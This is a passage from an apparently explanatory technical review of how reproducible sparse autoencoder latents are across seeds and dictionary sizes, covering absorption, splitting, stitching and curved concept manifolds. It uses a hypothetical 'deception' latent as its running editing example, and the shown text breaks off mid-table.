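Comparing dictionaries with a random baseline can show that training stopped too early. In Liu's experiment, reconstruction settled within 20 epochs (passes through the data), when the dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for over 1,000 epochs. Restarting dead latents produced a misleading early peak in similarity of 0.888 at epoch 10, but similarity later fell below the level SAEs reached without restarts.

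*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same delay. In short training runs, decoder similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training made the directions more alike, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind. The paper recommends a separate baseline for each metric and warns that comparisons between pairs of SAEs are not independent, since ten SAEs give 45 pairs from only ten training runs.

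Random directions are a weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so practically no latent would pass by chance. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two SAEs could resemble each other just because both reflect this variation. One could instead draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to initialise some of its baseline SAEs. Training SAEs on a model that has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, gives a still stricter comparison.

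### Why the published figures differ

Both Paulo and Belrose and Song and colleagues tested TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which makes their results on that model the easiest to compare.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Training steps | About 122,000 | About 244,000 |
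| Result | 42% of latents shared | PW-MCC of 0.82 |

Some of the difference comes from the metrics. Song and colleagues also sorted the matched pairs from two of their SAEs by cosine, and 83% were above 0.58. For the overall average to reach 0.82, those pairs must have averaged about 0.9, so between 54% and 83% of all pairs had a cosine above 0.7. That range is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than the 0.82 average seemed to be, especially since Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match. But it still suggests that Song and colleagues' SAEs agreed more.

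Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common latents falls as a dictionary grows and as k increases. Song and colleagues' settings favoured agreement. They used half as many latents and, for each type of SAE, chose the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Their 0.82 is therefore close to the best that TopK SAEs achieved in their setup, while the settings of an SAE from a public collection may have been chosen for reconstruction.

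The effect of the amount of training is harder to judge. Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens, which should have given them the higher agreement, because overlap increases with training. But their batches were so much larger that their SAEs took only half as many steps. Nobody has moved from one experiment's setup to the other's by changing one setting at a time.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compare six SAE designs under one protocol in *Beyond SAEs*. On artificial data with known features, most designs recovered the features well when the dictionary was small and the features were about equally common. Recovery fell sharply for larger dictionaries and for data in which a few features were very common and most were rare. They suggest that such differences in the data explain why earlier studies reported both success and failure. They also propose a method that computes each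 code by optimisation instead of with a trained encoder. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of the six designs.

Size alone doesn't cause low agreement, though. Song and colleagues got a PW-MCC of 0.79 for TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Those SAEs are half the size of the Llama SAEs, which had 30% of their latents in common.

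The two papers disagree more directly about how the SAE's method of enforcing sparsity affects overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, with a PW-MCC of only 0.47 for ReLU. Many of their ReLU latents were dead or almost dead, and such latents lower the average because training hardly shapes them. JumpReLU SAEs also had dead latents on Pythia and scored 0.49 there, but they scored 0.74 on Gemma. An engineer has no reason to edit a dead latent, so an average over the live ones would be more informative.

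Averages also hide large differences between common and rare latents. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched pairs that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, while those that fired more than 26,700 times averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose saw the same contrast between the rarest and most common latents, although many of their unmatched latents fired often. A safety-relevant latent may well fire rarely, in which case it could be much less stable than the average latent in its dictionary.

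Training a few more SAEs doesn't make every latent reappear. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with different seeds and found that about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some unmatched latents have accurate labels. One latent's label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this label predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent would fire on a text. The latent's assigned counterpart in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two latents was only 0.10.

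### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of how often single latents return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it returns in at most 5%.

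By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, with an average p̂ of about 0.75. The remaining 38% returned in only some runs. These shares are somewhat uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper lists 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
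|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, which supports Paulo and Belrose, but it leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, while TopK at k = 64 leaves 11%. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean lower stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has only a third as many unstable latents.

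When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in their TopK SAEs fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The increase from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowered it by less than two percentage points. The share of stable latents kept rising, but increasingly slowly.

The share of unstable latents also varied between models and layers. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10 of GPT-2, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 latents raised the share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less therefore doesn't always hold, and a figure from one model can't replace a test on another.

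### What unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAEs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' labels and 11% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. A label about letter patterns therefore suggests that a latent may be unstable, but retraining is still needed to check.

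Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the two groups contribute by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction. They compared removing N random stable latents with removing 4N random unstable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. After each removal, they measured explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given the reduced reconstruction. Removing many unstable latents barely changed explained variance and worsened prediction only modestly. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

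This is good evidence that a dictionary's stable latents account for most of its effect on average loss on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that editing an unstable latent is harmless or useless. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 hardly affects average loss, even if it determines what the model writes at that token. The experiment also removed latents in groups and didn't test steering. Steering with a latent doesn't depend on how often it fires, so the effect could be large even if removing the latent changes little.

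### Reproducible subspaces

When a latent fails to return, the new dictionary may lack its direction altogether, or it may cover the same region with different directions, as dictionaries A and B did for a single plane. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues looked at unstable latents as a group.

They first estimated how many dimensions the unstable latents fill, using the effective rank of their decoder directions. This is exp(−Σₖ qₖ log qₖ), where qₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. In equally large samples, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and stable ones about 620. Next they took the subspace spanned by the main directions of the unstable group in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable group lay in it. The subspace captured nearly as much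 of that group as of the group from its own run.

So the unstable latents come from much the same region in every run, even though their individual directions change. But that region is very large. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a random direction in this space. Knowing that a latent lies in the unstable region therefore doesn't give the engineer a small group of latents to edit together.

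Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the subspace is small. They placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The plane itself still matched across SAEs far better than chance. This fits the independence condition for unique codes, which fails when three or more directions lie in one plane.

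The artificial case shows that a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, even though the subspace can still be recovered. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. Some could arise because training stopped at a bad solution.

An engineer who can choose the dictionary can also build a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that returned most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as the original. Some latents moved towards less stable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

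### SAEs for a model that has learned nothing

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, across a wide range of matching thresholds. SAE training alone therefore doesn't explain the stability they found in the trained model.

The automatic labels were much less informative. Labels for latents in the random model's SAEs could still predict well when those latents would fire. A random network's activations depend on its input words, so a latent can respond to a recognisable set of words even if the model has learned nothing about them.

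Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random initial values. One version froze the decoder directions, so two runs with different seeds would have unrelated dictionaries. Another kept each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, and a third froze the encoder vectors. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A good label and a successful edit in one SAE are therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the latent from the model.

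In its conference abstract, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends cross-seed stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weight control supports its use as a null check. It is less certain that stability can separate latents that match the model's own features from those that don't. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But each data point was a whole dictionary, so the correlation doesn't show that the stable latents within a dictionary are the correct ones.

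SAEs can differ between runs even when they recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The best-matching latents recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.95, yet PW-MCC was only 0.77, because the spare latents provided several good approximations to each feature and different runs learned different ones. A latent can also return in every run even though it mixes features. All runs minimise the same loss, so if an L1 penalty favours a jazz latent that includes some of the music direction, training will tend to produce that latent with every seed.

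### A latent found in 70 of 95 reruns

Suppose the engineer's "deception" latent has a counterpart in 70 of 95 reruns. Its estimated reappearance probability is then p̂ = 70/95 ≈ 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.81 if the reruns are independent. The latent is neither stable nor unstable under Gerasimov and colleagues' definitions.

Smaller tests are much less informative. A latent that returned in three of four reruns would have nearly the same p̂, but the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.95. Even if it returned in all three of three reruns, its reappearance probability could be as low as 0.37, and it takes 59 matches in a row to be 95% confident that the probability is above 0.95. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the average of a dictionary, but that average draws on thousands of latents.

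Based on the 70 matches, if this SAE is retrained with the same settings, the new dictionary has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing a latent whose cosine similarity with the original latent is at least 0.7. Random directions would almost never match this well, so the latent isn't an accident of one run.

In the other 25 runs, the rule "ablate the matched latent" can't be applied because no latent matches. Unless the engineer decides beforehand what to edit in that case, if anything, the edit is not well defined for those runs. How close each run came to a match also matters. A best cosine of 0.69 is hardly different from a match, while a best cosine of 0.2 means that no single latent comes close, although a combination of several might.

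The 70 counterparts may also differ a good deal from the original. Steering by α with a direction whose cosine is exactly 0.7 adds 0.7α along the original direction and 0.71α at right angles to it, so slightly more of the edit goes sideways than forwards. The counterparts can differ even more from one another. If two of them each have a cosine of 0.7 with the original, their cosine with each other can be as low as

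2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02

This is the same formula as Guttman's index for two versions of a factor. The 70 matches could therefore fall into two groups that are almost at right angles to each other but are counted as the same latent. To rule this out, the engineer should report the cosines among the counterparts along with p̂.

Ablation also requires the counterparts to fire on the same tokens, which p̂ doesn't measure. The engineer can check this by comparing the codes as well as the dictionaries, as Nelson and colleagues do.

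The 0.74 estimate is neither the probability that the model has a deception feature nor the share of dictionaries in which the edit has the same effect. Fewer than 70 edits might agree, because matched latents can fire differently, or more than 70 might, because an output can be insensitive to the directions in which the latents differ. The estimate holds only for SAEs of the same size, trained in the same way on the same text.

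## Testing whether a latent survives a change of dictionary size

Nothing in the model determines whether an SAE should have 4,000 latents or 400,000, so the engineer has to choose. Suppose the "deception" latent appears in every rerun at 16,384 latents but has no counterpart at 65,536. The edit then depends on a dictionary size that the engineer may have picked for convenience.

### When one latent becomes several

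Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2. The smallest, with 768 latents, has one latent for days of the week. In an example of feature splitting, an SAE with 49,152 latents has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus a few that fire on several days. The direction of the smallest SAE's day-of-the-week latent is close to the average of the directions for single days.

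Sparsity favors splitting because a single weekday latent can represent only what the days have in common. To reconstruct the activation for Monday accurately, the SAE needs a second active latent for the difference between Monday and the average day, whereas a dedicated Monday latent is enough by itself. Seven dedicated latents take up more of the dictionary, but the training loss penalizes active latents, not the number of latents in the dictionary.

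The two dictionaries allow different edits. Ablating the weekday latent removes the common part on all seven days, whereas ablating the Monday latent removes both the common part and the part specific to Monday, but only on Monday.

Splits can also appear within a single dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They detect such splits with a classifier limited to k latents. If allowing one more latent raises the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. Such a split is fairly harmless, since an engineer who looks for "starts with L" will find both latents.

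### When a general latent has gaps

Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 fires on tokens starting with "S". Its F1 score of 0.81 makes it look like a good spelling latent, but it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short" instead.

Latent 1085 also carries the spelling information. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear classifier finds in the activations, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But on the word "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating latent 1085 hurt the answer far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when they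 first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, which shows that the model was using the spelling information inside the "short" latent.

A small calculation from the same paper shows why training favours this. Let g be the general direction ("starts with S") and s the specific one ("short"), at right angles and of length one. The word "short" always starts with "S", so the only inputs are g and g + s. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption:

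| | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | g − βs | g |
| Specific latent | s | s + βg |

On the input g, the general latent has activation 1 and the specific latent is silent. On g + s, the activations are 1 − β and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − β)g + (s + βg) = g + s

Reconstruction is perfect for every β, but the total activation on g + s is 2 − β, so an L1 penalty pushes β towards 1. The specific latent's decoder direction is longer than one when β > 0. Rescaling it to length one changes the total to 1 − β + √(1 + β²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as β goes from 0 to 1. At β = 1 the general latent is inactive on "short", so one active latent replaces two, and a TopK SAE can use the freed slot for something else.

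In the earlier example, an L1 penalty favoured a jazz latent that includes some of the music direction, which is a case of absorption. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In an artificial dataset where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

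### What ablation leaves behind

The same calculation gives the result of each ablation on the input g + s:

| β | Left after ablating the general latent | Left after ablating the specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | g |
| 0.5 | s + 0.5g | 0.5g |
| 1 | s + g | nothing |

With full absorption, ablating the general latent does not change the input, while ablating the specific latent removes the general feature along with the specific one. Absorption does not affect steering with the general latent, because its decoder direction is still g, but steering with the specific latent adds some of g as well as s.

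In Chanin and colleagues' main artificial test, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. An engineer who ablated the general latent would miss a fifth of the inputs that contain the general feature. The average effect could still look satisfactory, because the edit works perfectly on the other four-fifths. For a "deception" latent, the missed cases might be a whole category, such as lies about money, and the engineer would not discover this from an input-side label based on the latent's strongest activations.

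### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption on first-letter spelling because the right answer is known for every token. They take the tokens that a linear classifier gets right but on which none of the main latents for the letter activate. On each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the classifier gets right.

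By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

A newer measure needs no ablation. It splits the activation's component along the classifier's direction p into contributions zᵢ(dᵢ·p), one for each latent, and computes how much of it comes from latents other than the main ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a version of this measure to families of concepts as well as to letters. The measure is also the current standard in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*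 page, Matryoshka SAEs do best on absorption. These SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general latents have to reconstruct activations without the specific ones.

The projection and ablation measures can disagree. Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, applied both to whether a word is capitalised. Under the projection measure, absorption appeared on 12% of candidate tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. Under the ablation measure, it appeared on none of 727 tokens for Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 for Gemma-2-9B. Capitalisation may be spread over many latents, in which case no single latent replaces the main one. These results cover only one property and one family of SAEs, but the difference matters for editing because a latent can contain part of a direction without the model's answer depending on that latent.

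### Stitching two dictionaries together

Absorption and splitting both cast doubt on the hope that a large enough SAE would find the model's own features. That hope requires canonical units, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines as unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If latents had all three properties, every edit would have one clear target. If a dictionary is incomplete, some edits are impossible in it, and if its latents aren't atomic, one edit changes several things at once.

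Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching. They took a latent from a larger SAE, added its contribution zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction of a smaller SAE, and measured the error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine with any latent in the smaller one. Bussmann and Leask give the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents to the SAE with 768:

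| Latents of the larger SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (highest cosine 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

By this sorting, 657 latents (43%) were novel, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, is a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note". An engineer working with the smaller dictionary therefore has no "make sure" latent to edit.

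Retraining alone doesn't explain the 43%, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7. But cosine similarity is only a rough guide to what a latent contributes. Almost a third of the "similar" latents still lowered the error, and the researchers had to lower the threshold they used for GPT-2 to 0.4 for Gemma.

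Similar latents can't simply be added, but they can replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries wherever their cosine similarity was high enough, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Most swaps raised the error somewhat and lowered the number of active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups, they could move step by step from one dictionary to the next larger one. Growing a dictionary therefore adds missing information and describes existing information with fewer active latents.

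### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are combinations of the smaller dictionary's latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to describe a coloured shape, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine whenever the dictionary has room for them, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

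The larger dictionary is then worse for editing. With six latents, ablating "blue" removes the colour of a blue square but keeps its shape. With nine latents, the only one active on a blue square is "blue square", so ablating it removes both the colour and the shape.

To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

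The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test whether the meta-latents made sense as parts of a latent, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's label out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those latents reduced accuracy only slightly.

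This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary share components with one another, but weaker evidence about the model. Almost half of the variance is unexplained, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. A direction can also be a sum of other directions without the model computing it that way.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of atomic latents, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best dictionary size for a classifier that could read only one latent varied across eight datasets. They also tested concept removal by ablating the latents for one class and checking whether performance dropped only for that class. Scores on this test tended to fall as dictionaries grew, though not steadily.

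The second result deserves little weight. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the test behind it, Targeted Probe Perturbation. When 50 latents were ablated, the most that Leask and colleagues used, rerunning the test on the same SAE with different random seeds gave scores whose standard deviation was 23% of their mean. When 500 latents were ablated, scores got worse the longer an SAE was trained.

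Choosing the dictionary size by task is sensible if the goal is an edit that works, but it doesn't make the edit well defined across sizes, because specifying the edit then requires stating the dictionary size.

### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs may find real units. If their recovery theorem applies, a larger dictionary should keep the common features that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. They derive three predictions: many latents should persist in every larger dictionary, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and general latents that disappear through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

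Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. When they matched latents by activation correlation instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

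To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Those directions overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections alone doesn't explain the agreement among SAEs.

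The third prediction concerns absorption directly. The table follows the latent for the prefix "a" in one of the models. Each number is the share of inputs with a given two-letter prefix on which the latent fires:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

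At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate in place of the general latent in most of its cases, and each contains part of the general direction. At 131,072, the general latent covers all its cases again, alongside the specific latents. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available for the family. If there is only one, the best choice is a general latent. If there is one for each member, the best choice is a set of latents that mix the general and specific directions. With one more than that, the SAE can separate the general direction from the specific ones.

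The number of active latents also matters. The SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents used 32 per text, and the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the number to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may mainly result from too few active latents. This could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. Dvořák similarly found, for spelling in Gemma, that the absorption rate fell from 0.127 with 22 active latents to 0.010 with 445. But Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents have first-letter latents that also fire on many wrong tokens.

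The persistence results are strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries merely divide everything more finely, but weaker evidence that any particular edit is well defined. About 70% of 4,096 latents persisted, which is roughly 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Common latents persisted more often than rare ones. Peng and colleagues also did not test residual streams, where most edits are made.

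Ablating a latent can also have different effects in two dictionaries even when its direction persists. The "a" latent in the dictionary with 2,048 latents consists almost entirely of the general direction, with a weight of 0.92, so matching by cosine similarity would pair it with the "a" latent in the largest dictionary. Steering with either latent would have nearly the same effect. But on "ab" inputs, ablating the latent from the 2,048-latent dictionary does nothing three times out of four, while ablating the one from the largest dictionary nearly always removes something.

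### Several latents for one direction

A dictionary can also be too large for the concepts it has to cover. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list five criteria that latents must meet to serve as the units of an explanation, which they call atomic interpretable units: no two latents duplicate each other, every concept has a latent, each latent stands for one concept, no latent is dead, and only a few are active at once. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or merge some concepts, and one with more has to leave latents unused or duplicate them. What counts as one concept depends on the level of detail the user wants, so the criteria alone don't determine a correct size.

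They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, paying special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation. Within a typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. They were also slightly harder to explain. Given a latent's label, a language model put three texts in the right order of activation 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, though this gap was absent for two of the seven SAE types. The duplication matters more for editing, since dominant latents are natural targets.

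Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for a form of duplication in which latents with nearly the same direction fire on different inputs. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, with 7 of those times together. Adding the first direction to activations where neither latent was active raised the score of "aim" as the next token by 0.56 on average, and adding the second raised it by 0.61. The two patterns of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

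In sharding, two latents have similar directions but fire at largely separate positions. Steering with either latent is therefore nearly the same edit, while ablating them affects almost entirely different tokens. Ablating a single latent also misses cases under absorption, but there a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's inputs, whereas in sharding neither latent is the general one. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, and in 15.3% one latent's positions lay mostly inside the other's. Zhang and Wang checked the effects in detail for only a few pairs, so neither percentage is a count of confirmed cases.

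### Concepts that curve

Some concepts may have no single direction in the model, although we have so far assumed that each concept has one and that the SAE finds it imperfectly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as colours, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, which the paper calls a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses this shape.

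If a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle, no single latent is the right one. Suppose the circle has radius one and a dictionary has four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every point on the circle is a positive sum of two neighbouring latents. Rotating all four latents together by any angle changes neither the reconstruction nor the average total activation, which is 4/π ≈ 1.27. The training loss is therefore the same for all the rotated dictionaries.

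Their ablations differ, though. For the point at 30 degrees, ablating the strongest of the original latents leaves a vector of length 0.5 at 90 degrees. If the latents are turned by 45 degrees, ablating the strongest one leaves a vector of length 0.26 at −45 degrees. Neither vector is on the circle, so neither edit changes the concept to another of its values. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why editing single latents is often unreliable for such concepts, and that equally valid choices of directions may also explain some of the variation between training runs.

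A larger dictionary can cover the circle with many latents, each covering a short arc. If N latents are evenly spaced and only one is active at a time, the largest reconstruction error is sin(180°/N), which is 0.43 for 7 latents and 0.045 for 70. For a continuous concept, the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so there is no natural size at which splitting stops. For the days of the week, splitting can stop at seven latents because only seven points on the circle occur.

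Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small fixed group of latents that spans the space the manifold lies in, or tile it with latents that each cover one region. In Llama they found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where the manifold is represented by many overlapping latents, far more than the number of dimensions in that space. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, firing once every ten years. In artificial data, capture worked best with about four active latents and got worse with fewer or more. Allowing more active latents, the remedy that Peng and colleagues' results suggest, may therefore not help with curved concepts.

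Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds don't count against atomic features, because separate features whose activations are correlated can produce a curved shape. They recovered such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. The shape alone therefore can't settle whether the model has separate features or a continuous surface. A better test would follow the latents for one such concept through several dictionary sizes. The boundaries between latents should stop moving once the dictionary is large enough if the features are separate, but keep moving if the surface is continuous.

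### Tracing a latent through three dictionaries

An engineer can check a particular latent without settling that debate. The check requires the original dictionary, a smaller one and a larger one, all trained on the same layer and text. Reasonable starting sizes are a quarter of the original and four times the original.

1. Collect inputs on which the concept is present, using labels that don't come from any SAE, and sort them into kinds. Add inputs on which it is absent.
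2. In the smaller dictionary, list the latent's parents, meaning latents whose directions are similar to its own. In the larger one, list its children in the same way. Use a same-size retraining to judge what cosine to expect.
3. Add any latent that often fires on the labelled inputs, whatever its direction. Latent 1085 would fail any reasonable cosine threshold for "starts with S", and Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosines don't group the latents of one manifold, while patterns of joint firing do.
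4. For each kind of input, record which latents fire and how much each contributes along the concept's direction, zᵢ(dᵢ·p), where p comes from a linear classifier trained on the labels.
5. Where the original latent is silent, ablate the latents that fire instead and see whether the model's output changes.

The result is a table of coverage. This one is invented, for a "deception" latent in a dictionary of 16,384:

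| Labelled inputs | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 white lies | "Falsehood" fires on 38 | "Deception" fires on 37 | "Deception" fires on 36 |
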